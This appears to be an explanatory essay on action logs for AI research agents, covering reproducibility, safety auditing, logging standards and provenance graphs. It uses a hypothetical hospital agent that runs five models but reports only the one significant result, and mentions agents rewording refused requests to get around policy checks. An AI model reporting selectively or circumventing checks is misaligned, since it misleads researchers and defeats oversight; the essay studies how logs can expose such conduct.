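# Action logs of AI research agents: one record for scientific reproducibility and safety auditing

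## What research agents do and who needs a record of it

A research agent is a language model that works towards a research goal by choosing and using tools over many steps. The tools might be a search engine for papers, a Python interpreter or a robot arm. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that passes it context, runs the tools it calls and returns the results. A run is one execution of a task, from first instruction to last output, and the action log is the time-ordered record of what happened in it. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as an agent if it picks the next step itself within at least one stage of research, but not if a person drives every step with separate prompts.

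Scientists want action logs to check or repeat the work. Overseers, such as a laboratory's safety staff or the researchers' employer, want them to see whether the agent did only what it was allowed to do. There is already a lot to record. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) drew on 207,000 research sessions with that company's models alone.

### Literature, data and laboratory agents

A literature agent finds papers, reads them and writes about them. The SurveyAgent in *ReasFlow* (2026), a system for applied mathematics, searches a built-in paper database and the online index Semantic Scholar, looks up reference lists, writes an outline and drafts a related-work section. A review tool scores the draft on criteria such as citation format and coverage of key references, and the agent revises it until the score passes a threshold. Someone who reads only the finished section sees neither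 the rejected drafts nor the searches, which are one place where such tools can fail. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) tested AI tools against a benchmark of 102 articles. Nearly all the tools' quotations were word for word, but their searches had gaps and their judgement of importance was unreliable. One tool cited all 18 of the substantial articles, but it did so by citing nearly everything.

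A data-analysis agent writes and runs code on a dataset. Claude Science, which Anthropic released in beta in June 2026, is a current example. Its coordinating agent can start other agents, query biological databases and send jobs to a laboratory's own computing cluster. It asks before accessing new resources. By Anthropic's own account in *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026), every figure comes with the exact code and software environment that produced it, a plain-language description and the full message history. Mackenzie, in *Early verdicts on Claude Science*, reports that scientists praised many of the features but thought the reasoning needed work. A saved history may help someone find bad reasoning, but it does not correct it.

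A laboratory agent plans or carries out physical experiments. Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, let an agent submit samples to a liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry instrument, which separates a mixture and identifies its components partly by mass. People had prepared a plate of 28 wells to compare six oxidant systems for making an azo dye. The agent chose the order of measurement, interpreted the spectra, flagged failed samples and ranked the oxidants, placing potassium permanganate far ahead of the rest. It once worked for 8 hours 27 minutes without a message from the researcher, submitting 13 wells and analysing 16 results.

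Mistakes have more serious consequences in a laboratory than on a screen. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) points out that a wrong command can damage equipment, waste scarce materials or create a hazard. Wrong commands are not rare. *LabApprentice* (2026) cites a study in which agents could use the workstations of an automated chemistry laboratory. Experts judged only 24.9% of the 607 protocols the agents dispatched to be executable.

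### One cycle of an agent's work

The three kinds of agent run on much the same loop, which InfoQ (2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the instructions and the user's message to the model as context (a model call). The model's output may include reasoning text, which it writes on the way to an answer, and may include a tool call, which is a request to do something outside the model. The harness runs the tool with the inputs the model specified, appends the tool call, the reasoning and the result to the context, and calls the model again. The loop ends when the model returns a closing message instead of another tool call.

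The context therefore grows with every cycle. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and exhaust the context window, the most text that a model can handle in one call. The agent therefore also has to manage what stays in the window, and by the two-hundredth step the window may not contain everything that has happened.

A measurement in the dye campaign illustrates the loop. The model's context contains the objective, the plate layout and the results so far. The model outputs a request to submit a particular well. The harness checks that request against the emergency stop, the limits that the researcher approved and the rules for the instrument's method. A database service checks that the sample exists, and a service on the instrument's computer checks that the instrument is free and the method is on the approved list.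 If every check passes, the well joins the queue. Otherwise, the model receives an error message. When the measurement finishes, a background program copies the result files, updates the campaign's ledger and starts the agent's next turn.

Software can record an entry in the log, or event, at each of these points: when the harness sends the context, when the model replies, when a check passes or refuses a request, when the instrument returns data, and when a person approves something. If no software records the step, the log has no event for it. Liu and colleagues counted 465 tool calls in the main campaign, and the checks refused or deferred 12 of them. In one of these, the agent tried to inject a sample before the researcher had enabled it to act. The software blocked the attempt, and the agent posted the request in the shared project room for the researcher to review.

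Some events happen outside the loop. About twenty minutes after approving the campaign, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the limit on injections from 20 to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went directly into the campaign record without going through the approval step. Other events happen inside a supplier's service. Moore (2026), in *The Trust and Transparency Problem in Commercial Agentic AI for Healthcare*, distinguishes auditing what an agent produced from understanding how the system works. On a commercial platform, the user typically cannot fully inspect the built-in prompts, the routing between models or the policy on retries. A user's log of such an agent can therefore be accurate but have gaps the user cannot fill.

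### Reproducibility, replicability and safety audit

Reproducibility means that the same data and code give the same result. Replicability means that a new study, with new data, agrees with the old one. A safety audit examines whether an agent's actions stayed within its permissions and followed safety rules, and who is responsible for them. People use the two scientific terms loosely. For example, *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) introduces reproducibility as a defining feature of science, then cites a 2015 project in which only 36% of psychology studies replicated with statistically significant results, a finding about replicability.

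The dye campaign shows how different the questions are. A reproducibility check tests whether the agent's analysis code produces the same ranking again from the recorded chromatograms, so the log has to point to the files, the code and the settings. Liu and colleagues did a closely related check by measuring the peaks in the same chromatograms with the instrument vendor's software instead. Permanganate again ranked first by a wide margin, but the best wells of the next three oxidant systems were too close together to rank, at 7.4 to 8.2% of the top well's response.

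Replicability here means whether permanganate would again perform best on a newly prepared plate. The original campaign leaves this open because it ran each condition in a single well, with no replicate reactions. A log can't settle the question either, but a second laboratory can use it to learn what to do and what to watch for, including the two wells that gave no usable data and a third that the agent set aside as a poor draw.

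An auditor of the same campaign would ask whether the agent used an unapproved method or exceeded its budget. It did neither, and the campaign's 20 injections would have fit within even the original limit. The auditor would still want to know who raised that limit and on what authority, though the answer doesn't affect whether permanganate makes more dye.

### Why a methods section no longer suffices

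Science has long relied on the methods section of a paper for much of this. The person who made the choices writes down the ones that mattered, and a doubtful colleague can ask about the rest. Mo argues that neither practice works for agents. When an agent explores 10,000 configurations overnight, nobody can reconstruct its choices from memory, so they have to be recorded as it works. The figure is Mo's illustration, but the scale is realistic. Torres (2026), in *No. 032*, summarises an October 2026 preprint in which thousands of agents working in parallel each analysed one part of a whole-brain atlas and finished within minutes. A colleague can still question an agent about its work, but the answer may not reflect how the agent reached the result, and the agent has no reputation to lose if the answer is wrong.

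The same agent also does not always do the same thing. Liu and colleagues later ran their agent on archived data from the fully measured plate, using a simulator in place of the instrument. The simulator returned the file for a well only after the agent had selected that well. With a budget of four injections, two of three campaigns found the best condition and one did not, although the agent, the analysis tools and the submission checks were identical in all three. A methods section that named the model, the instrument and the budget would describe the failed campaign and the successful ones equally well. Three campaigns are too few to estimate a failure rate.

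One way round the problem is for people to redo the checking themselves. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) describes how an agent searched the medical index PubMed and the full texts of papers and supplied verbatim quotations, after which the researchers read every cited work. This is a good approach for one article, but it isn't practical at the scale at which Jérôme Lecoq, a neuroscientist at the Allen Institute, uses Claude Science. According to Anthropic, Lecoq's sub-agents read thousands of papers and have helped to produce about ten reviews, many over 100 pages long, with other agents checking the citations.

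Mo accepts the objection that human reasoning is opaque too and that scientists have never minded. Kekulé, for example, claimed to have found the structure of benzene in a dream. Mo draws on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's distinction between how people arrive at an idea and how they justify it. On that view, a log has to show which data supported which conclusion, but it need not expose the model's inner workings. A mathematical claim may not need even this much because, as Ding and colleagues observe, a proof assistant (a program that checks formal proofs) can verify a proof without any reference to where it came from. Most data analysis and laboratory work has no such checker, so Mo's case looks strong there. Even a flawless proof doesn't show which files the agent opened while finding it.

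Ding and colleagues examined 24 working systems and found that 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds (the starting numbers that determine a program's random choices) or the execution traces needed to reproduce a run. Most of the systems were agents for computational research, where such material is easiest to share.

### What scientists want to verify

The fullest recent account of what researchers themselves would check is Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, published on 25 November 2026. Ai2, a non-profit AI institute in Seattle, interviewed 17 scientists in the natural, applied and social sciences. EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026) adds that the interviewees were from the United States and that Ai2 regards the study as exploratory, not as a survey of scientific opinion or a test of particular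 agents. Interviews with 17 people from an existing network can identify scientists' worries but cannot show how common they are.

Several of the scientists already compared AI-generated answers with the original publications. They feared confident answers with subtle errors and tools that retrieve only the studies supporting a hypothesis. Besides checking the answer, researchers may also need to know which sources the agent left out, whether it followed the method they asked for and what information it accessed. Ai2 sorts these concerns into five dimensions of trust: validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency.

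Different research agents need different checks. A literature review needs to be checked for conflicting evidence the agent overlooked and claims the cited papers do not support. Checking a data analysis means finding out which methods the agent used, which files it opened and whether the results can be reproduced. In a laboratory, the check is whether the agent respected physical limits such as temperature and toxicity, and in research with human participants, it is who could see their data. These checks cover both scientific quality and permission. Ai2's proposed tests for coding agents, which nobody has built yet, could likewise assess both whether the code works and whether the agent opened files outside its authorised scope.

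Other studies, with similarly small or particular samples, suggest the same. Participants in *From Overload to Insights* (2026), a study of AI support for scientists who analyse complex data, would rely on an agent if they could trace its sources, follow its steps and intervene when they wanted to. Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 laboratory and field scientists for *Beyond the Desk*. Some were unwilling to risk any AI errors in certain procedures, such as surgery to implant sensors in rodent brains, and a better log would presumably change little for those procedures.

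In *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, Pennock (2026) argues that an agent cannot be an author because nobody can hold it morally responsible, and that the scientists who use it must oversee it, disclose its part in the work and answer for the outcome. They probably cannot do this for a run of several hundred tool calls without some record of the calls.

It is unclear whether one log can serve both reproducibility and auditing, because the two uses require partly different records. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that stored reasoning traces, intermediate data and code could improve reproducibility, and that analysis of the same logs might expose fraudulent or incompetent behaviour by the agents. A laboratory that wants to repeat the dye screen needs the full recipes, chromatograms and analysis code, but has little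 use for the 12 refusals. An auditor needs those refusals, as well as a record of when the researcher enabled the agent and who raised the limit, and could mostly do without the chromatograms. The scientists whom Ai2 interviewed wanted agents' work open to inspection and sensitive data closed to outsiders, but a complete log of work on sensitive data may well contain that data.

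## What an action log must contain

In an invented example, a hospital researcher asks an agent whether patients who get a phone call within 48 hours of leaving hospital are less likely to come back within 30 days. The agent is allowed to read a table of 12,480 discharges, from which the hospital has removed the names, and to run Python code inside the hospital's secure computing environment. The agent has no internet access, and no file may leave the environment until the hospital's data manager has approved it.

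The agent tries five model specifications, which differ in which patients they include and which factors they adjust for. The first includes all patients and adjusts for age and sex. The second also adjusts for hospital ward, and the third adds a separate effect for each doctor, but the fitting software fails to find a solution for the third. The fourth includes only patients over 65 and adjusts for age, sex and ward, and the fifth also adjusts for previous admissions. Only the fourth gives a p-value below 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the agent reports only that one.

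Seven entries from its action log might look like this:

| Event | Time | What happened | Payload (shortened) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 09:02 | Researcher sends the task | "Do calls within 48 hours reduce 30-day readmission?" |
| 8 | 09:06 | Agent reads a file | discharges.csv, 12,480 rows, hash 7c1e… |
| 14 | 09:15 | Agent fits specification 1 | All patients; age, sex; odds ratio 0.96, p = 0.41 |
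| 22 | 09:33 | Specification 3 fails | All patients; age, sex, ward, doctor; no solution |
| 27 | 09:41 | Agent fits specification 4 | Over 65; age, sex, ward; odds ratio 0.86, p = 0.03 |
| 41 | 10:20 | Data manager approves an export | results.csv |
| 44 | 10:46 | Agent exports a file | results.csv, hash 91d0… |

The payload is the content of an event, as distinct from the fact that it happened. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. In practice, it changes whenever the file does. An odds ratio below 1 means that patients who got a call had lower odds of returning than those who did not. The reported effect was no longer significant once the agent accounted for previous admissions (p = 0.28 in specification 2 and p = 0.19 in specification 5).

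Readers of the paper would know only about event 27, while anyone with the log could count the attempts. Selective reporting breaks no access rule, so an auditor who checked only permissions would miss it and examine events 41 and 44 instead, which have no bearing on readmissions.

### Capture points

Software can record these events in several places, but no single place captures everything. The model interface is the connection over which the harness sends context to the model and receives its output. Recording there captures the full prompt, the settings, the reasoning text and every tool call the model requested. It also helps identify which model answered. A harness may request a model by a general name and get a reply from a specific version, so OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has separate fields for the two. OpenTelemetry is an open-source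 project that defines common formats for monitoring software. The recorded provider can still be wrong, because some services pass requests on to another company's model.

The available evidence varies by supplier. According to *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions* (2026), Anthropic's interface places tool calls and their results in the message history, so an investigator has to work through the messages to reconstruct the sequence. OpenAI's Agents SDK, a software kit for building agents, produces a separate trace of model outputs, tool calls, automated checks and handoffs between agents. In both cases, the model interface doesn't capture what a tool did beyond the text it returned. Anthropic also runs some tools on its own servers, where a customer's harness can't monitor them.

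A tool server, the software that receives and carries out a tool call, is closer to the action. A gate in front of the server can record each request before the server acts on it, including requests the gate refuses. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of one such gate, Aegis, which allows a call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. Aegis stores the tool's name, the full arguments, the output, the time and the decision. It added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. It blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The attack set is too small to show how Aegis would do against a determined attacker, but the timing figures are good evidence that such records can be collected quickly enough.

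Aegis does not capture the full chain of delegation behind a call. If one agent hands a task to another, the gate records the second agent's request and may have no trace of the first agent. It may also miss what a general-purpose tool does once called. Event 14 is a single call to the Python interpreter, but the script inside it could open any file the interpreter can reach.

The operating system can fill some of that gap, since every program has to go through it to open a file or use the network. OpenTelemetry (2026) released version 1.0.0 of its eBPF Instrumentation on 30 October. It collects measurements and traces from running Linux programs without changes to their source code, so the agent's developer doesn't need to have added logging. It mainly covers traffic between services, such as request rates, errors and delays. A hospital that wanted a list of every opened file would need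 another tool, such as Linux's own audit system. Operating-system records also contain little information about why an agent acted. A record might show that a process opened discharges.csv at 09:06, but not that it did so to answer a question about phone calls.

Human approvals often happen outside this software, in a conversation or an email, so the log needs a separate way to record them. *TRACE* (2026), a set of principles for governing AI-assisted research, proposes that a researcher accept, return or refuse the agent's work in their own words, under their own name. The researcher should also see the agent's consequential choices. For example, an agent revising a paper in response to comments might drop a citation and reorder two hypotheses without being asked. If the approval screen shows only that the agent has dealt with every comment, those changes go into the paper without anyone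 having decided on them. An approval event can establish who approved what and when, but not how carefully they reviewed it.

The number of events is manageable, at least for short tasks. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), which uses such records to diagnose faults, puts a typical run at tens to a few hundred entries, and a run of one database assistant at 64. It also argues that diagnosis requires the identity of each agent, the decisions of automated checks and the messages between agents, in addition to model and tool calls.

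### Fields for reproducibility and fields for audit

No published standard sorts the fields of a log by use. One reasonable sorting is as follows.

| Field | Reproducibility | Safety audit | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Needed | Needed (mainly the version) | Another version may act differently, and an auditor must know which system acted |
| Full prompt | Needed | Needed | It shapes every choice and may contain a hostile instruction |
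| Tool arguments and results | Needed | Needed | Without them, a reader knows that the agent acted but not what it did |
| Code and data hashes | Needed | Needed | They identify the exact file that the agent used or a person approved |
| Software environment | Needed | Useful | Library versions can change results, and a library may be compromised |
| Random seeds | Needed | Little use | They fix the random choices in an analysis |
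| Failed and abandoned attempts | Needed | Needed | They expose selective reporting and repeated tries after a refusal |
| Identity and permissions | Little use | Needed | They establish who acted and what they were allowed to do |
| Approvals | Useful | Needed | They establish who accepted a step, and may explain a change of method |
| Network and file access | Useful | Needed | They reveal data leaving, and inputs that nobody declared |

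Half of the fields are necessary for both purposes, though often for different reasons. A statistician needs the failed attempts, for example, because p = 0.03 is much weaker evidence when it is the best of five tries than when it is the only one. They also matter to an auditor, because an agent that rewords a refused request and succeeds may have got around a rule. A developer who tidies the log by keeping only the successful path makes it unreliable for both purposes.

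Off-the-shelf logging can leave out content needed for both reproducibility and auditing. As of April 2026, OpenTelemetry's conventions require software to record the operation and the provider in each entry on an agent. They recommend also recording the temperature (a setting for how random the model's output is) and the number of tokens (the units of text that a model processes). System instructions and chat history are opt-in, so a laboratory that accepted the defaults could have a record of each prompt's length but not its text.

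*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes software that records the tool's name and an identifier for each tool call and, optionally, a short preview and a hash of the arguments in place of the full arguments. Someone who still has the original arguments can check them against the hash, but a scientist who has only the hash can't recover the arguments and so can't repeat the call.

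Repeating a model request with the same seed only makes the same result "more likely", according to OpenTelemetry's description of its seed field. This is weaker than what a seed usually does in ordinary statistical code. In the hospital study, the seeds for the Python script and the model are therefore separate fields that differ in how much they help reproduce a result. Runs that use laboratory instruments need further fields, such as the measurement method and the calibration.

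### The five dimensions of auditability

Nian and colleagues start from the verdict an audit should produce, which they write as V = (s, c, ν, r, σ). Here s is the action, c is its context, ν is the finding that the action complied with or violated a stated policy, r is the responsible component or chain of components, and σ is the guarantee that protects the evidence from alteration. Each element requires its own kind of evidence, which gives five dimensions of auditability.

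Action recoverability has two measures: the share of relevant actions that appear in the log, and the share of necessary fields that are preserved for each action. An entry that records a database query but omits its text and the data returned does well on the first measure but badly on the second.

Lifecycle coverage concerns c, and includes retries, fallbacks, approvals and handoffs. Nian and colleagues give the example of an agent that reads customer records and then tries to send an email. A policy check blocks the first attempt. The agent changes the text, tries again, gets a person's approval and sends the email. An auditor who sees only the records query and the final email can't tell whether the email was routine or a way around the policy. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that the measure does not distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded. Explicit markers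 at the start and end of each phase might solve this.

Policy checkability, for ν, is the share of rules for which an auditor can determine compliance from the log. Responsibility attribution, for r, is the share of actions an auditor can trace back through the tool and the agent to the person who set the task. Evidence integrity, for σ, ranges from records that anyone can change unnoticed to digitally signed records.

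Nian and colleagues argue that a verdict that lacks any of these five dimensions is incomplete or untrustworthy. They treat privacy as a constraint on how people collect and keep evidence, not as a sixth dimension. They compared eleven earlier works with the framework and found that none covered all five dimensions. Evidence integrity and lifecycle coverage were the most neglected. The framework covers only conduct, so a log could do well on every dimension and still lack the seeds and library versions a scientist needs to repeat the analysis.

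Their one formal result concerns policy checkability. Let π be a machine-checkable rule, F_π the set of fields required to decide it, and S_π the steps of the run whose records could help decide it. If at least one field in F_π is missing from the record of every step in S_π, the outcome is ⊥ rather than "comply" or "violate", meaning that nobody can decide the rule from the log.

The hospital's export rule is a good test of a log's contents. The agent may export a file only if the data manager has already approved that file. To apply the rule, an auditor needs the time and content of the approval, the identity of the approver, and the time and content of the export. Event 41 records the data manager's approval of results.csv at 10:20. Event 44 records the export of results.csv at 10:46, with the hash 91d0…. The approval came before the export and the file names match, so the agent appears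 to have complied.

However, the agent had 26 minutes in which it could have rewritten the file. The approval entry contains the file's name but no hash, and the export entry contains only the hash of the exported file. An auditor therefore cannot tell whether the agent exported the table of results that the data manager saw or a table of patient records under the same name, and logging more prompts would not help. If the approval form had saved a hash of the approved content, the auditor would only have to compare the two hashes to determine whether the agent complied with the rule.

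Nian and colleagues say that this is not a deep result, and it depends heavily on the word "required". The proposition applies only when the auditor cannot reach a verdict without the missing field. Suppose the operating system's audit log showed that no program wrote to results.csv between 10:20 and 10:46. The auditor could then conclude, without a hash, that the agent complied. Or if the export had come before any approval, it would be a violation whatever was in the file.

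It is still useful as advice about the order of work. A hospital should write its rules first, then list the fields each rule needs, and then configure the log, because nobody can add the missing hash afterwards. The same applies to scientific questions. Nobody can determine whether the researcher chose specification 4 before seeing the results unless the log records when the researcher chose it.

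### Full transcripts and short decision records

A complete log of the hospital run might contain a few hundred events, and few readers of the resulting paper would go through them. Trattner (2026), in *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, proposes a much shorter record, kept during the work, that would let other people check the decisions AI influenced. The disclosures that journals require show that a researcher used AI, but not which decisions it influenced. For the hospital study, a decision record might need only a few lines stating that the agent tried five specifications, that the researcher chose the fourth, and why.

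Action logs could supply information that published papers often omit. UC OSPO Network's *who did the thinking* describes a review of 547 environmental science papers from 2024 to 2026 that used language models. The papers routinely named the model but almost never recorded which analytical approaches it had suggested, or which ones the researchers accepted, revised or rejected. *Disclosure is not documentation* similarly distinguishes a statement that someone used AI from a structured account of the task, the model, the prompt or type of prompt, what happened to the output and how a person checked it.

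Requiring the full transcript instead would burden researchers. *Against mandatory prompt disclosure in AI-assisted scholarship* points out that even modest use of a language model over a writing project can produce dozens of conversations and hundreds of prompts. Someone then has to find them, export them, remove private material and anonymise the rest for peer review. That may take many hours and adds nothing to the paper, and some researchers would probably avoid the work by not mentioning the AI. *Beyond integration*, on research that mixes qualitative and quantitative methods, sensibly suggests deciding what to report by how much an interaction mattered to the method rather than by the number of prompts.

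These arguments are stronger against publishing transcripts than against keeping them. A harness can save a run automatically, which removes most of the work of assembling a transcript, though it would still need redacting. A short decision record also depends on its author knowing which choices mattered and being willing to list them. In the hospital example, a researcher who had seen only the agent's draft would honestly record the one specification it mentioned, but the log would also contain the other four. A decision record is also a poor basis for a safety audit, because a researcher summarising the choices behind an analysis has no reason to include a file request that the harness refused.

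Software can check part of a short record. *DADR* (Data Analysis Decision Records) is a simple file format in which people write down the decisions behind an analysis. Software then assesses whether the code follows those decisions, and a language model can read existing code to propose decisions that nobody had written down. This would catch a paper that claimed to adjust for ward when the code did not, but it would miss the four unreported specifications if the agent had deleted their code. The best arrangement is probably to publish a decision record that cites event numbers, and to keep the full log where a reviewer or auditor with good reason can look up those events. For the hospital study, the entry on the choice of specification would cite events 14, 22 and 27, and the events for the other two specifications.

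### The Singapore Consensus and OpenTelemetry

The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities favours the fuller kind of log. It came out of a May 2026 meeting in Singapore and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. A companion report on managing agent risks makes auditability one of ten principles and divides the work between those who build agents and those who deploy them.

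Developers should build logging that captures inputs, tool calls and their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning traces. In the companion report, reasoning traces include how the agent broke down its goal, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. Developers should also give users a way to inspect what an agent did on their behalf. Deployers, such as the hospital, should adapt the logging to their setting, protect the log, make tampering evident and set up alerts that help staff respond to incidents. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating software is responsible for keeping their logs coherent.

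The part about influence requires more than software can currently deliver. A harness can record which documents entered the context before a decision and what the model wrote about them, but that reasoning text may not describe how the model reached its answer. The developers' list is also geared towards auditing, and it omits seeds, software environments and data hashes. A hospital that followed it exactly might satisfy its safety staff and still be unable to reproduce specification 4.

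If each developer implements such a list in a different format, an auditor needs a new tool for every agent. OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI are the leading attempt at a common vocabulary. They treat a model call, a tool call or the start of an agent as a span, or one timed step, and standardize the names of its fields. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026 and had not made an official release from it by 21 August. According to *The Two-Ledger Model* (2026), a November paper on tracking the costs of AI agents, the conventions now also cover workflows and the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools. Their overall status is still "Development", so field names may change, and a laboratory should record which version it used.

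The vocabulary also lacks terms that an auditor needs. The April 2026 version had eight predefined operation names, including ones for calling an agent, running a tool and retrieving documents, but none for a person's approval. Developers may add their own names, but then two hospitals could record the same kind of approval in ways that no common tool would recognise.

Adopting the conventions also takes work for each new agent framework. According to OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), engineers have to find where they can attach the recording, match the framework's operations to the standard names, test the result and maintain it as the framework changes. The project is testing whether a team of agents can do much of this, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code. Other formats use similar vocabulary. For example,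 *Agent Behavior Mining* (2026) extends XES, an established standard for logs of business processes, with events for model calls, tool calls and handoffs between agents, and most of its AI fields match OpenTelemetry's.

A shared vocabulary does not by itself link events. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system in which five agents each write their own log, so following one request means combining the logs of every agent it reached. Passing a common identifier with each message would make this easier. Even within a single log, as Nian and colleagues observe, a trace records what each step did but not what it relied on. The hospital log does not link the results.csv of event 44 to specification 4 rather than specification 1, so a reader has to guess from the order of events.

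## Linking events into a provenance graph

Event 27 in the hospital log, the fit of specification 4, used discharges.csv, which the agent had read 35 minutes earlier at event 8. It used nothing produced by event 22, the failed fit of specification 3, which came only eight minutes before it. A reader could not learn either fact from the timestamps alone. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentTrails* that this is normal for agent logs. A tool call may reuse something from many steps back or combine the outputs of several calls, while two neighbouring calls may be unrelated.

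Some failures make sense only to someone who knows these dependencies. *GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a price, holds a reservation and then confirms it. If the price changes between the first and last steps, the confirmation is wrong even though every step ran in the right order.

A provenance graph uses linked nodes to record which data, actions and actors a result came from. Software can build the graph during the run or try to reconstruct it from the log afterwards, which is less reliable.

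### The W3C PROV model

The usual vocabulary for such graphs is PROV, from the World Wide Web Consortium. The consortium's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines three types of node. An entity is a physical, digital or conceptual thing "with some fixed aspects", such as a file, a printed book or an idea. An activity, such as running a script, happens over a period of time and acts on entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. Agents can be people, organisations or software, so the hospital's researcher and the research agent both count as agents.

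Seven core relations connect the nodes. The relation *used* links an activity to an entity it drew on, and *wasGeneratedBy* links an entity to the activity that produced it. Between nodes of the same type, *wasDerivedFrom* links an entity to an earlier one it came from, and *wasInformedBy* links an activity to another whose output it used. The other three assign responsibility: *wasAssociatedWith* links an activity to a responsible agent, *wasAttributedTo* links an entity to a responsible agent, and *actedOnBehalfOf* links an agent to the one that delegated to it and keeps part of the responsibility.

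W3C defines an entity by its "fixed aspects," so a car in Boston and the same car in Cambridge can be two entities. Files can also change, so the results.csv that the data manager approved and the one that the agent exported should be separate nodes unless their hashes match.

Suppose that event 36 of the hospital log, which the earlier extract left out, is the script that wrote results.csv, and that the file contains only the reported estimate. The graph around that estimate would then have these links:

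| From | Relation | To |
|---|---|---|
| Fit of specification 4 (event 27) | used | discharges.csv, hash 7c1e… |
| Fit of specification 4 | used | Script for specification 4 |
| Fit of specification 4 | wasAssociatedWith | Research agent |
| Research agent | actedOnBehalfOf | Researcher |
| Odds ratio 0.86 | wasGeneratedBy | Fit of specification 4 |
| Writing of the table (event 36) | used | Odds ratio 0.86 |
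| results.csv | wasGeneratedBy | Writing of the table |
| Export (event 44) | used | results.csv |

The links between data and activities point from a result back to its origins. The other four fits also link to discharges.csv, but no path leads from results.csv to them.

### Backward and forward queries

A reader of the hospital's paper may want to know where the odds ratio of 0.86 came from. A backward query starts at results.csv and follows the links through event 36 to event 27, and from there to the script and the version of discharges.csv with hash 7c1e…. This mainly helps reproducibility, because a second team gets the exact code and data it needs to repeat the calculation without reading a few hundred events.

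However, the backward query misses the unreported attempts. Specifications 1, 2, 3 and 5 contributed nothing to the number, so they are not among its ancestors. Someone who ran only this query would get a correct and complete account of where the number came from, but would not learn that it was the best of five tries.

A forward query starts from an input and finds what it may have affected. Suppose the hospital discovers that discharges.csv lists the wrong ward for some patients. Following the links forward from the file leads to all five fits (including the four unreported ones), results.csv and the export, so the researcher knows what to rerun. If the problem were instead that the file still contained patients' dates of birth, an auditor would run the same query to find out whether anything made from the file had left the secure environment, and would arrive at event 44.

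A graph that links whole files can flag too much. It flags specification 1, even though the wrong wards cannot have changed that result, which adjusts only for age and sex. Linking to individual columns would avoid this false flag. W3C illustrates the general problem with a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painting activity used the paint and generated the picture, but the picture does not derive from that paint. PROV leaves users to decide when one thing derives from another. The research workbench described in *AIPOCH Open-Science* (2026), which can export a session with its history, therefore records how strong the evidence for each link is. Attaching a file to a message is weaker evidence of use than the software observing the agent open the file, and even opening a file does not prove that the calculation depended on it.

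Neither query shows why the agent fitted specification 4 or why the researcher accepted it. Alnasir (2026), in *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows*, notes that a record of task B following task A does not show why B ran instead of C. To show that, the record also needs the model version, the input to the decision and the rule that turned the model's output into a choice. Such reasons are easy to lose. *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook* (2026) reports a seven-month audit of a notebook used by both people and language-model agents. One of the choices at issue was which of several curve fits to accept, similar to the choice among the hospital's specifications. The notebook had no field for the reason, so it appeared only in the free text of a single agent study.

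### PROV-AGENT

PROV dates from 2013 and has no terms for prompts or model calls. Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) added these terms in *PROV-AGENT*. The group works at Oak Ridge and Argonne, US national laboratories where agents increasingly run alongside conventional simulations.

The activities in this scheme include ordinary computing tasks, an AgentTool (one execution of a tool by an agent) and an AIModelInvocation (one model call). The entities include Prompt, ResponseData and DomainData (the scientific inputs and results). Two other kinds of entity record where a task ran and how much processor time and memory it used. An AIModel node stores the model's name, provider and settings such as temperature. An AIAgent is a type of PROV agent.

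A model call uses a prompt and a model and generates a response, which the graph attributes to the AIAgent. A *wasInformedBy* link connects the tool execution to the model call. Since the simulation's tasks and the agent's tool executions share the same data nodes, a single query can trace a decision to its prompt and then to the sensor reading used in that prompt. Agent frameworks that save prompts and responses typically store them separately from the rest of the workflow, so a reader would have to match the two records by hand.

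Flowcept, the group's open-source provenance software, collects the events. When the tool server starts, Flowcept creates an AIAgent node with an identifier and a name. The developer makes two small changes to the code. The first adds a decorator, a line above a Python function that makes other code run around it, to record the function's inputs and outputs each time the agent calls the tool. The second sends the tool's model calls through a wrapper called FlowceptLLM, which records each prompt and response along with the model's details, and can record the response time. Flowcept then links the tool execution to any model calls it depended on.

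This takes a developer little work, but a tool without the decorator gets no AgentTool node. A file that a function opens without naming it in its inputs or outputs would probably be missing too. The first version also stored only the agent's identifier and name, though the scheme has room for the versions of the agent and its tools, which a safety audit would need.

Souza and colleagues demonstrated PROV-AGENT on a planned system for printing metal parts. Sensors collect data as the printer deposits each layer. A physics model on a supercomputer predicts the results of various settings for the coming layers, and another program scores the options. An agent running GPT-4o receives the scores, its earlier decisions and the users' guidance, and picks an option. Each decision becomes an input to the next, so a mistake at layer 2 can affect every layer above it, and a part may have thousands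 of layers.

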